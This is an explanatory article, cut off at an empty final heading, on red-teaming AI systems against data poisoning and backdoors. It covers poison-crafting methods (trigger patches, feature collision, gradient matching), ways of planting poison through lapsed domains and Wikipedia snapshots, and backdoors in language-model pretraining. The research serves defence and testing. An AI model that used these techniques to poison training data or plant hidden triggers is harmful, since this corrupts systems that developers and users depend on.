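# Red teaming AI systems against data poisoning, and why the tests are hard to standardise

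## What poisoning is and how a red team tests for it

Data poisoning is an attack on an AI system through the data it learns from. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, such as labelled photographs, emails that users have marked as spam, or billions of pages of text from the web. Anyone who can alter some of those examples, or add new ones, can influence what the model does later without touching its code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2e2025, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. It distinguishes this from evasion, where the attacker changes the inputs a model receives in use but not the model itself, and from model poisoning, where the attacker takes control of the model's parameters,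 the numbers that training produces. A red team tests for poisoning by acting as the attacker with the owner's permission.

The earliest known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. There are few cases outside the laboratory, because an attacker needs some way into the training process, but Vassilev and colleagues list several against systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under a day in 2016. Spammers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to retrain its filter. Someone fed VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, near-copies of one family of ransomware so that it would misclassify the family.

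Systems trained on huge web scrapes are exposed in a different way. Their datasets often consist of links, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain controls what its links deliver. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M this way. For LAION-400M, which holds some 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images.

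### Three goals

The crudest goal of poisoning is to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls this an availability attack, because a bad enough model is as useless as one that has crashed. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose framework inspired NIST's classification of poisoning, calls it indiscriminate poisoning. In an early example, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. Attacks like this are usually easy to notice, because accuracy and the other standard measures drop sharply.

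A targeted attack changes the model's answers for one or a few chosen inputs. For example, the attacker might want one malicious file to pass as harmless. The model's other answers stay the same, so its average score hardly changes.

The third goal is to plant a backdoor, which *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes as a rule inside the model that produces the attacker's chosen output when a certain signal (the trigger) is present and otherwise leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In 2017, Gu and colleagues published the first backdoor made by poisoning. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice, and the trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A backdoor takes more work than the other two attacks because the attacker has to act twice, first to alter the training data and again to present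 the trigger when the model is in use. The trigger also has to be rare in normal operation, because a common one would make the model misbehave in front of ordinary users, and somebody would investigate. Vassilev and colleagues include this rarity in their definition of a "trojan", a term many authors use for a backdoor.

### The threat model

Whether these attacks succeed depends on who is attacking, so a test begins with a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. Most of the terms come from NIST's taxonomy.

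NIST sorts attackers' goals by what they damage. Lowering overall performance is an availability breakdown. Targeted attacks and backdoors both violate integrity, because the system misperforms in the way the attacker intends. The third category is privacy. Generative systems such as chatbots have a fourth, misuse, which covers attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on a model. Misuse would include making a chatbot drop its refusals when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

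NIST's taxonomy refers to an attacker's access as "capability" and lists six capabilities for predictive systems. Three matter most here: control over some of the training data, control over inputs at the time of use (which a backdoor needs), and what NIST calls the label limit. The label limit applies when the attacker can supply examples but somebody else labels them. In malware detection, for example, anyone may submit a file to a security firm, and antivirus tools label it. An attacker in that position needs a clean-label attack, in which every altered example still carries a label that a human checker would accept. *SAGE* points out that such an attack will survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. However, a clean-label backdoor typically needs more poisoned examples to work.

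An attacker's access also depends on how the victim trains the model. Cinà and colleagues distinguish training from scratch on collected data, fine-tuning (further training of a ready-made model on a smaller dataset), and outsourcing all the training to another company. In the last case, the attacker may be the trainer and control far more than the data.

Tests vary in how much the attacker knows, from white-box to black-box. In a white-box test the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. Few real attackers know that much, but the test shows the worst case, which is what someone evaluating a defence wants. NIST's definition of white-box also includes the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the poison to get past it. In a black-box test the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send it queries. Everything in between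 is grey-box, though researchers don't apply the labels consistently. A common method is to design the poison against a surrogate, a model of the attacker's own that resembles the victim, and hope that it also works on the victim. Cinà and colleagues class this as black-box, while granting that the attacker has partial knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under grey-box, so two teams could run the same test and label it differently.

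Writing out what the attacker knows is safer. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, points to a scheme called FAIL that does this separately for the features the model uses, the algorithm, the training instances, and the attacker's leverage over them.

The poison budget has no heading of its own in NIST's taxonomy, which speaks only of control over "a subset" of the training data. Cinà and colleagues make it explicit as a percentage, *p*. If *D* is the clean part of the training set and *Dₚ* the poisoned part, then

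*p* = |*Dₚ*| / (|*D*| + |*Dₚ*|),

where the bars mean "number of examples in". Their survey counts anything up to 10% as a small amount of poison and up to 30% as medium. Those bands suit laboratory datasets. On the scale of LAION-400M a "small" budget could mean 40 million images, a thousand times what the expired domains would have given an attacker, so a budget needs to appear as a count as well as a share.

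### Why questioning a finished model is not enough

Much red teaming of AI consists of asking a finished model awkward questions and recording the bad answers. This works poorly against a backdoor, which has no effect without its trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every million ordinary inputs, a tester who tries 10,000 has about a 1% chance of encountering it. A trigger that the attacker invented may never occur by chance. The trigger also doesn't have to be a word or a patch that someone might guess. *You Are the Trigger* cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one that fine-tuning the model activates.

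*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds the promised accuracy. But the firm has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few of its least significant digits, and it sells this as a service. Spot checks on typical applications will not reveal the backdoor. The paper also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor such that no feasible amount of querying will find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. This result applies to a trainer who controls the whole process. The paper remarks that existing statistical defences suggest backdoors made by poisoning the data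 can probably be detected.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the poisoned data they learned from, so the scanner looks for these fragments and ranks suspicious strings by how strongly each one distorts the model's attention and output. The paper reports few false alarms in tests on language models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. However, the scanner requires the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

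*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes another method, which compares the suspect model with a public model assumed to be clean. The researchers fine-tune the public model until its internal activity matches the suspect's on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. One of their test models answers obsessive Harry Potter fans with a quotation from Voldemort. By one measure, prompts containing that trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored fewer than four above. An auditor would not have the trigger prompts, so in practice the method depends on scoring some prompts that are close to the trigger. The experiments used a pool of 518 groups of ten prompts. The researchers specified a few of the trigger-adjacent groups by hand, reasoning that any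 large collection would contain them, but that assumption may not hold for a very obscure trigger.

Even a perfect scanner could only show whether a particular model had been poisoned. The owner still wouldn't know whether poisoned data in the next batch could get past the company's checks, or how much of it an attacker would need. To find out, a tester usually has to alter the data and train a model on it.

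### Two kinds of exercise

Poisoning tests come in two kinds, and the word "red teaming" gets used for both.

In one kind of test, the red team attacks a copy of the training pipeline, the chain of steps from collecting data to the finished model. The team checks whether the poison gets in and whether it takes effect. A filter may discard the altered examples, or they may get through and make no difference. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) is a small study of whether poison takes effect, using three simple types of model and two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. *WAPP* covers more of the pipeline. It first measures at what point poisoning makes it unsafe for a firewall to learn from live traffic, and then tests how much it helps to filter out untrusted traffic before the firewall learns from it.

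The other kind tests the defenders. Organisers prepare models or datasets and poison some of them, and the defenders have to identify the poisoned ones. Because the organisers know the answers, they can count both misses and false alarms. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, aimed to develop ways to detect trojans in AI systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) lists test and evaluation staff from NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories, which suggests how much work it takes to produce fair material for such a test.

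A good result in one exercise does not remove the need for the other. A company might have a strong scanner for finished models but no check on incoming data, or the reverse. The red team can combine the exercises by giving the defenders a poisoned model left over from a pipeline test to examine.

### An invented exercise, step by step

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides a poisoning attack into four stages: the attacker finds a way into data collection, makes the poison, lets training contaminate the model, and exploits the result after deployment. A red team follows much the same path but also measures what happens. It sets a threat model, makes the poison, trains a model on it, scores the result, tests detection and writes a report. The example below and all its figures are invented.

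A recycling firm trains a classifier to sort photographs of waste into ten materials. It has 50,000 photographs, some from outside contractors who also supply the labels.

In this threat model, the red team plays a dishonest contractor who wants to plant a backdoor, so that the model classifies any item with a small yellow sticker as cardboard. The contractor can submit photographs and labels but cannot see anyone else's. He knows the ten categories and roughly what type of model the firm uses, which makes this a grey-box test. He can submit up to 500 photographs, or 1% of the training set.

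To poison the data, the team takes 500 photographs of bottles, cans and other things that are not cardboard, edits a yellow sticker into each, and labels them all "cardboard". It submits the batch through the contractors' usual channel, so that the photographs go through the same checks as any other delivery. The alteration follows the 2017 method, with a sticker in place of the patch. More refined attacks compute the alteration instead of choosing it by hand.

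**Training.** The team trains two models with identical settings, one on the poisoned set and one on a clean version in which the same 500 photographs appear without stickers and with their true labels. Training the second model doubles the computing, but without it the team couldn't tell the effect of the poison from the model's ordinary mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also measures the effect of poisoning against a similar unpoisoned model.

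**Scoring.** The firm has held back 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of each material. The team runs them unaltered through both models to measure clean accuracy. It then adds a sticker to the 9,000 that do not show cardboard and counts how many are classified as cardboard. The share of the 9,000 classified this way is the attack success rate. The team excludes photographs of cardboard because "cardboard" is the right answer for them with or without a backdoor.

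| | Model from clean data | Model from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (10,000 ordinary photographs) | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Stickered photographs classified as cardboard (of 9,000) | 90 (1.0%) | 8,550 (95.0%) |

The drop in clean accuracy amounts to 20 photographs in 10,000, and chance differences between training runs could account for it. No one checking only the usual figures would notice the poisoning. The 1% in the middle column shows that, without poisoning, a yellow sticker almost never makes a model classify a photograph as cardboard, so the poison accounts for nearly all of the 95%. How far to trust such a rate after a single training run is a separate question.

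**Detection.** The team then reviews what the firm's own checks found. A reviewer had looked at 200 photographs drawn at random from the 50,000. With 1% of the set poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned photograph is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The reviewer found two stickered bottles labelled "cardboard", recorded them as labelling mistakes and passed the batch. The sample had included poisoned photographs, but the check failed because nobody had told the reviewer that two such mistakes could be a sign of poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the labels would have been correct, so the reviewer would have had no mistakes of this kind to find.

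The team's report gives the success rate and both accuracies together with the threat model: a backdoor, 500 photographs out of 50,000, control over the labels, partial knowledge of the system, and one reviewer who samples 200. It also gives the type of model, the training settings, and the size and position of the sticker, so that someone else could repeat the test. The 95% figure applies only to that combination. If the firm starts to label contractors' photographs itself, the attacker loses control of the labels, and the team would have to make new poison and train again to measure the risk.

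## Making the poison and getting it into the training data

An attacker who poisons data can change some of the training examples, but the resulting model also depends on how the victim trains on them. To get the most effect from a few poisoned examples, he has to solve two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, which fits the model's parameters to the data. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of poison, which he judges by the model that training produces.

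If *D* is the clean data, *Dₚ* the poison and *θ* the model's parameters, the attacker's task is to

choose *Dₚ* within the budget to minimise *A*(*θ̂*),

where *θ̂* is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *Dₚ*, *θ*).

Here *L* is the training loss, which is high when the model fits its examples badly. *A* is the attacker's own loss, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. For a targeted attack, Cinà and colleagues combine in *A* the model's loss on the target, when the target carries the attacker's label, and its loss on ordinary data, which has to stay low so that nobody notices. For a backdoor attack, inputs containing the trigger replace the target. An attacker who wants general damage instead makes the loss on clean data as high as possible. Besides the number of poisoned examples, the budget can limit how far each one may differ from an innocent original and whether the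 attacker may choose its label.

### A model small enough to poison by hand

An invented classifier with a single measurement per example shows how the two problems are related. Its training data has nine examples at 0 labelled A and nine at 10 labelled B. Training averages the measurements in each class, and the classifier assigns a new example to the class whose average is nearer, so the boundary is halfway between the two averages, at 5. The attacker's target is an example at 4.6, which the classifier puts in A and he wants in B. He adds poison at 4.6 with the label B.

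| Training data | Average of A | Average of B | Boundary | Class of the target at 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 5 | A |
| One poisoned example added | 0 | 9.46 | 4.73 | A |
| Two poisoned examples added | 0 | 9.02 | 4.51 | B |

The first poisoned example lowers the average of B to (9 × 10 + 4.6) / 10 = 9.46 and the boundary to half of that, 4.73, which is still above the target at 4.6. The second moves the boundary below 4.6, and the target changes class. With ninety examples on each side, fifteen poisoned examples leave the boundary at 4.61, and the sixteenth moves it to 4.59. Ten times as much clean data therefore requires eight times as much poison, and the share of poison in the training set falls only from 10% to about 8%. This result follows from the averaging, so other kinds of model, including language models, may not behave the same way.

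In the small version, the attacker needs only one poisoned example if he places it anywhere below 2. At 0, for instance, it brings the average of B to 9 and the boundary to 4.5. But an example labelled B at 0 sits among nine labelled A, so anyone who looked at the data would suspect a mistake, whereas at 4.6 either label is plausible. A tester who tried one poisoned example at 4.6 and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that a budget of one is harmless, even though an attacker who didn't mind being conspicuous could succeed with it.

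### Why testers settle for approximate answers

In this example, the attacker can calculate the effect of any poison with a line of arithmetic. But a neural network's parameters are the result of many thousands of small training steps, each depending on the ones before. To find the best change to one pixel of one poisoned image, the attacker would have to trace that pixel's influence through the whole of training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls this intractable for deep networks.

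Finding the best poison is hard even for much simpler models. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) study logistic regression, a standard method that predicts one of two classes from a weighted sum of features. In their version, training has exactly one solution, so they can replace the training step with an equation that the trained model must satisfy. This leaves a single problem, but it multiplies the unknown poison by the unknown weights, so a search can settle on poison that is better than any similar poison but still far from the best. On most of the eight datasets they tried, attacks found by such a search made the model's predictions worse. Their reformulation also gave much tighter limits on what a perfect attack could achieve, but proving that any particular attack was the best remained difficult.

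In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the worst attack that a given budget allows on small linear models. They write the poison, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem, which a solver solves exactly. The answer holds only for one set of starting parameters and one order of the data.

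An exact answer is informative whether the attack succeeds or fails, because if the best possible attack fails, every other attack with the same budget fails too. When an approximate attack fails, a better method might still have succeeded. Red teams nearly always use approximate attacks, so their results give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

There are several ways to approximate the nested problem. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) includes poisoning experiments that alternate between the two problems, updating the classifier 20 times for each update of the poison. The classifiers were small, for handwritten digits and tiny colour photographs. MetaPoison, a 2020 method, calculates the poison's effect a couple of training steps ahead instead of following training to its end. It was the first to work on deep networks that the victim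 trains from scratch, but Geiping and colleagues estimate that making one set of poison takes as much computing as about 8,900 ordinary passes through the training data. Most attacks on image classifiers use shortcuts that avoid the nested problem, and these differ in what the attacker has to know.

### A trigger with a changed label

The simplest way to make the poison, which the recycling firm's red team used, requires no optimisation. The trigger appears in all the poisoned images and in no others, so it is the most reliable clue to their label, and the model learns to use it.

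In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first tried this on handwritten digits, adding bright pixels in a corner that is always dark in the originals. In one version, they trained the model to classify each triggered digit as the next one up. It did so more than 99% of the time, and its error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a clean model. They then used American road signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The poisoned model classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

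The attacker in these experiments was the company that trained the model, so it could change the training settings. In some of the digit attacks, the researchers had to do this before the model would learn the poisoned examples properly. A contractor who only supplies photographs could not have done so. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tested a much weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor any of its training data and could only add a few examples. Against face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images, around 50 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90%. Five were enough if the attacker only needed the system to misidentify images similar to one chosen photograph. The researchers also showed that the trigger could be a physical object, such as a particular pair of reading glasses.

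This construction therefore requires very little knowledge, which makes it a natural choice for a black-box test. However, it needs control over the labels. A careful reviewer might also catch the images it produces, because the label is wrong and the trigger may be visible.

### Feature collision

An attacker who cannot choose the labels needs poison that looks correctly labelled. Feature collision produces such poison by exploiting the way neural networks classify images. Most of a network's layers convert an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those numbers. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly the same features.

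Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog. He starts from an ordinary photograph of a frog and adjusts its pixels until its features match those of the aeroplane, while the picture still looks like a frog. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, write this as choosing the poisoned image *x* to minimise

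‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²,

where *t* is the target (the aeroplane), *b* is the innocent base image (the frog) and *f* is the part of the network that computes features. The first term measures how far the poison is from the target in features. The second measures how far it is from the base image in pixels, and *β* sets how much that matters. A large *β* keeps the picture clean but makes the match in features worse.

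A human checker sees a frog and approves the label "frog". According to *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the attack, an unpoisoned model would take the altered frog for an aeroplane, because its features lie among those of aeroplanes. Training on the correct label moves the boundary until the altered frog is on the frog side. The target has almost the same features, so it tends to cross over as well, and training does not correct this because the target is not in the training set. This works like the poisoned example at 4.6, except that the measurement is hidden inside the network and the label looks right.

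For this to work, the attacker needs the exact target image and *f*. The victim also has to leave *f* nearly unchanged, as happens when a company downloads a ready-made network and retrains only its last layer. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) deals with an attacker who doesn't know which network the victim uses. Different networks compute different features, so a poison that matches the target in one may not match it in another. The attacker therefore makes the poison match in several networks at once. The attack is harder still when the victim trains from scratch, because the features then change throughout. When Geiping and colleagues tried feature collision on an 18-layer network trained from scratch, it succeeded about 1% of the time.

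Claims that poison is "clean-label" also need checking. In the formula, *β* discourages visible changes but doesn't rule them out, and Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduce a poisoned image of a cat that nobody would recognise as a cat. Their own benchmark drops the second term and instead limits the change in any colour value to 8 on a scale of 255. A red team that claims to have made clean-label poison should show it to the people who would review it in practice.

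The same method can hide a backdoor. If *t* is an image with a trigger patch, the poison takes on the patch's features without visibly containing it, and the attacker shows the patch only when the model is in use.

### Gradient matching

Each step of training computes a gradient, which is used to adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the current examples. If the attacker could put the target into the training set with a false label, its gradient would keep pushing the model towards the mistake, but a reviewer would probably reject such an example. Geiping and colleagues found a way to produce a similar gradient from correctly labelled images.

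Let *gₜ* be the gradient that the target would produce if it carried the false label, and *gₚ* the combined gradient of the poisoned images with their true labels. The attacker makes small changes to the images to minimise

*B* = 1 − (*gₜ* · *gₚ*) / (‖*gₜ*‖ ‖*gₚ*‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. *B* is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The formula ignores their lengths because these vary too much during training to be matched throughout.

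The attacker starts with a trained clean model. He takes some images from the class he wants the target classified as and gives each a small random alteration. He improves the alterations over 250 steps, randomly cropping and flipping the images because the victim is likely to do the same in training. He runs this process from eight random starting points and keeps the set of alterations with the lowest *B*. The clean model's parameters stay fixed throughout, which saves a great deal of computing. Poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, took less than four hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days.

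The shortcut's weak point is that the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of parameters, while the victim starts from random parameters and passes through thousands of other sets. The paper proves that ordinary training will reduce the attacker's loss if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. There is no proof that the gradients will stay aligned, but when the researchers measured the alignment in a poisoned network, its average stayed positive throughout training. With 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned and no colour value changed by more than 8, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against an 18-layer network trained from scratch.

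This attacker knows the type of network and the exact target image. He does not know the victim's starting parameters or the order of the data, and he needs only the images he alters. Geiping and colleagues call this grey-box. They also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the type of model. The false label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs but came first in only one.

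### Getting the poison in

All of these attacks assume that the poison reaches the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observe that a large literature makes the same assumption, and they set out to check it.

The researchers began with the lapsed domains behind image datasets such as LAION-400M. Someone who buys one of these domains can change the pictures that users download from then on, but not the captions, which are part of the dataset. The researchers checked which domains in ten datasets were for sale. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or a similar collection, COYO-700M, by spending $60 on the domains that offered the most images for the money. Older datasets are more exposed, since more of their domains have lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have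 bought control of 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting them.

Buying a domain helps an attacker only if people still download the dataset's pictures from it. To check whether they do, the team bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Their server returned an error message instead of an image, so they did not poison anyone's data. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

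The researchers measured the effect of poison separately, on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, while keeping the original captions, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model misclassified the image they had targeted 60% of the time. In a second version, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

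An attacker can poison training data through pages they don't own, such as Wikipedia articles. Many builders of text datasets use Wikipedia's regular snapshots instead of the live site. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so researchers could predict most copying times to within about half an hour. Using records of how long past vandalism had lasted, they calculated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% across Wikipedias in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that blocks on suspicious accounts and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

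Some of these attacks have since become harder. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. The most popular download tool gained an option to check the hashes. COYO-700M has only a looser fingerprint, which tolerates resizing and can be fooled by an attacker. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

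Strict checking also discards usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Website owners routinely resize and recompress pictures, so a user who requires a match loses 1.8 million images to avoid perhaps a handful of bad ones, and some users will prefer not to check. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the scripts people used to download the images did not check them. To find out whether a company is protected, a tester has to look at what its downloader does with a mismatched image.

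Without lapsed domains, an outsider may struggle to supply much data. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten everyday things, such as "dog" and "truck", and found that no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results for any of them. They add that in a dataset with 1,000 classes, an attacker who controlled a tenth of one class would control only 0.01% of the whole. Many laboratory experiments allow the attacker 1%, which is realistic for an insider or a large supplier but high for the owner of one website.

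### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that somebody had already used the domain trick. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions they found a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement, and they found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M. As of 2023 they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

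Most recorded attempts involve systems that take in public contributions directly, where poisoned data is easy to insert. Cinà and colleagues mention Chinese and Korean chatbots that picked up offensive language, much as Microsoft's Tay had. They also cite a group of extremists who uploaded pictures of ovens on wheels labelled "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

Other people publish material in the hope that developers will collect it. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish huge numbers of pro-Kremlin articles in many languages. It has few human readers, and some researchers who follow it suspect that the articles are meant for the programs that gather text for language models. Chatbots have repeated some of the network's claims, but this is weak evidence of poisoning, because a chatbot that can search the web may have found the articles while answering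 the question rather than learned the claims from its training data.

Some artists poison their own work in self-defence. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes slight changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on enough such pictures learns wrong associations, such as linking the word "dog" to the appearance of a cat. Its makers hope to discourage companies from using art without permission. As with the Pravda network, outsiders can observe the attempt but have no good way to measure the result, since developers seldom disclose what they trained on or filtered out.

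### Testing entry and effect separately

Red teams have access to the pipeline, so they can avoid that uncertainty by measuring each stage separately. Suppose a team submits 500 poisoned images, trains a model on whatever gets through, and sees no effect. The poison may have been too weak, or a filter for near-duplicates may have removed 480 of the images, in which case an attacker who varied them more would get a different result. The team can tell which happened if it counts the remaining images before training. It can then test the effect of the 20 images that got through, and of all 500, which a more careful attacker might get through.

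The condition of the poisoned samples that get through the pipeline matters as much as their number. Pipelines crop, resize and compress images, which may remove the small alterations that the attack depends on. In one of Geiping and colleagues' experiments, random cropping and flipping during training cut the success rate from 100% to about 33% when the attacker had not prepared for them. A test of the poison's effect should therefore use the files that come out of the pipeline, not the ones the team originally made.

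The two tests also differ in effort and risk. A test of entry needs no training. The team can send harmless marked examples and count how many arrive, much as Carlini and colleagues logged requests without serving any poison. A test of effect may require training the model many times, but the team can run it on a private copy, where the poison cannot reach anybody else.

Many exercises skip entry and copy the poison straight into the training folder. This is reasonable for comparing two training methods, or for finding out how much damage an attacker already inside could do. But the team has to assume a poison budget, and the result does not show how likely the attack is. The team has not tested whether an outsider could reach the data source, what that would cost, whether he could control the labels or captions, or whether his examples would arrive in time and pass the filters. Nor does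 it learn whether the people responsible for catching the poison would notice it. Had the recycling firm's red team skipped entry, it would have measured the same success rate but not learned that the reviewer let the batch through.

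## Testing large language models with smaller stand-ins

The recycling firm's red team could train its classifier twice to see what the poison did, but pretraining one of the largest language models costs far too much to repeat for a test. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Even small models are expensive to pretrain. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining a model with 4 billion parameters took four and a half days on 16 H200 graphics processors, and the leading commercial models are orders of magnitude larger.

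Testers poison a smaller stand-in model and extrapolate the results to the large one. Some pretrain the small model from scratch, while others take a partly trained model and continue its pretraining on poisoned text. Others poison only the fine-tuning data, which is cheap enough to try on a commercial model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) saves money by combining many experiments, including two poisoning tests, in a single pretraining run of a model with 1 billion parameters. This works only if the experiments don't interfere with each other.

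With any of these methods, the team has to decide how much poison to give the small model so that the result applies to the large one. Researchers used to set it as a percentage. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly allowed the attacker 0.1% of the training tokens.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether poisoning should be measured as a percentage of the training data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 study that found it made the best use of a fixed amount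 of computing. The smallest model read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, to see how the amount of clean data affected models of the same size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

The harmless backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it at any point in pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse anything.

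To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is higher when the tokens in a text are harder to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the writing had noticeably deteriorated by then. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The threshold for this backdoor is therefore between 100 and 250 documents. The backdoor also took hold at similar stages of training in small and large models.

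The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much clean text, but this gave it no visible protection.

### Count or percentage

Measuring poisoned data as a count rather than a percentage changes what a test implies about large models. The table uses the average length of Souly and colleagues' documents, 1,680 tokens, and its last row is invented.

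| Training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 20 trillion tokens (invented) | 0.000002% | about 12 million |

A tester who sets the attacker's budget at 0.1% of the training data will conclude that large models are safer, because the attacker would have to plant millions of documents. If the budget is 250 documents, the tester will conclude that large models are easier targets, because the attacker's work stays the same while the developer collects more text from more places where the attacker could plant those documents.

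Many experiments cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the amount of poison or on its share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens of poison. To separate the two effects, a team has to vary the amount of clean data.

Souly and colleagues did vary the amount of training data, but in their main series the models grew along with it. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. The runs with half and double the text suggest that dilution matters little, but they cover only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. Developers often train for longer. The full training run that Zhang and colleagues scaled down used about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter for a model with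 7 billion parameters.

### Batches and fine-tuning

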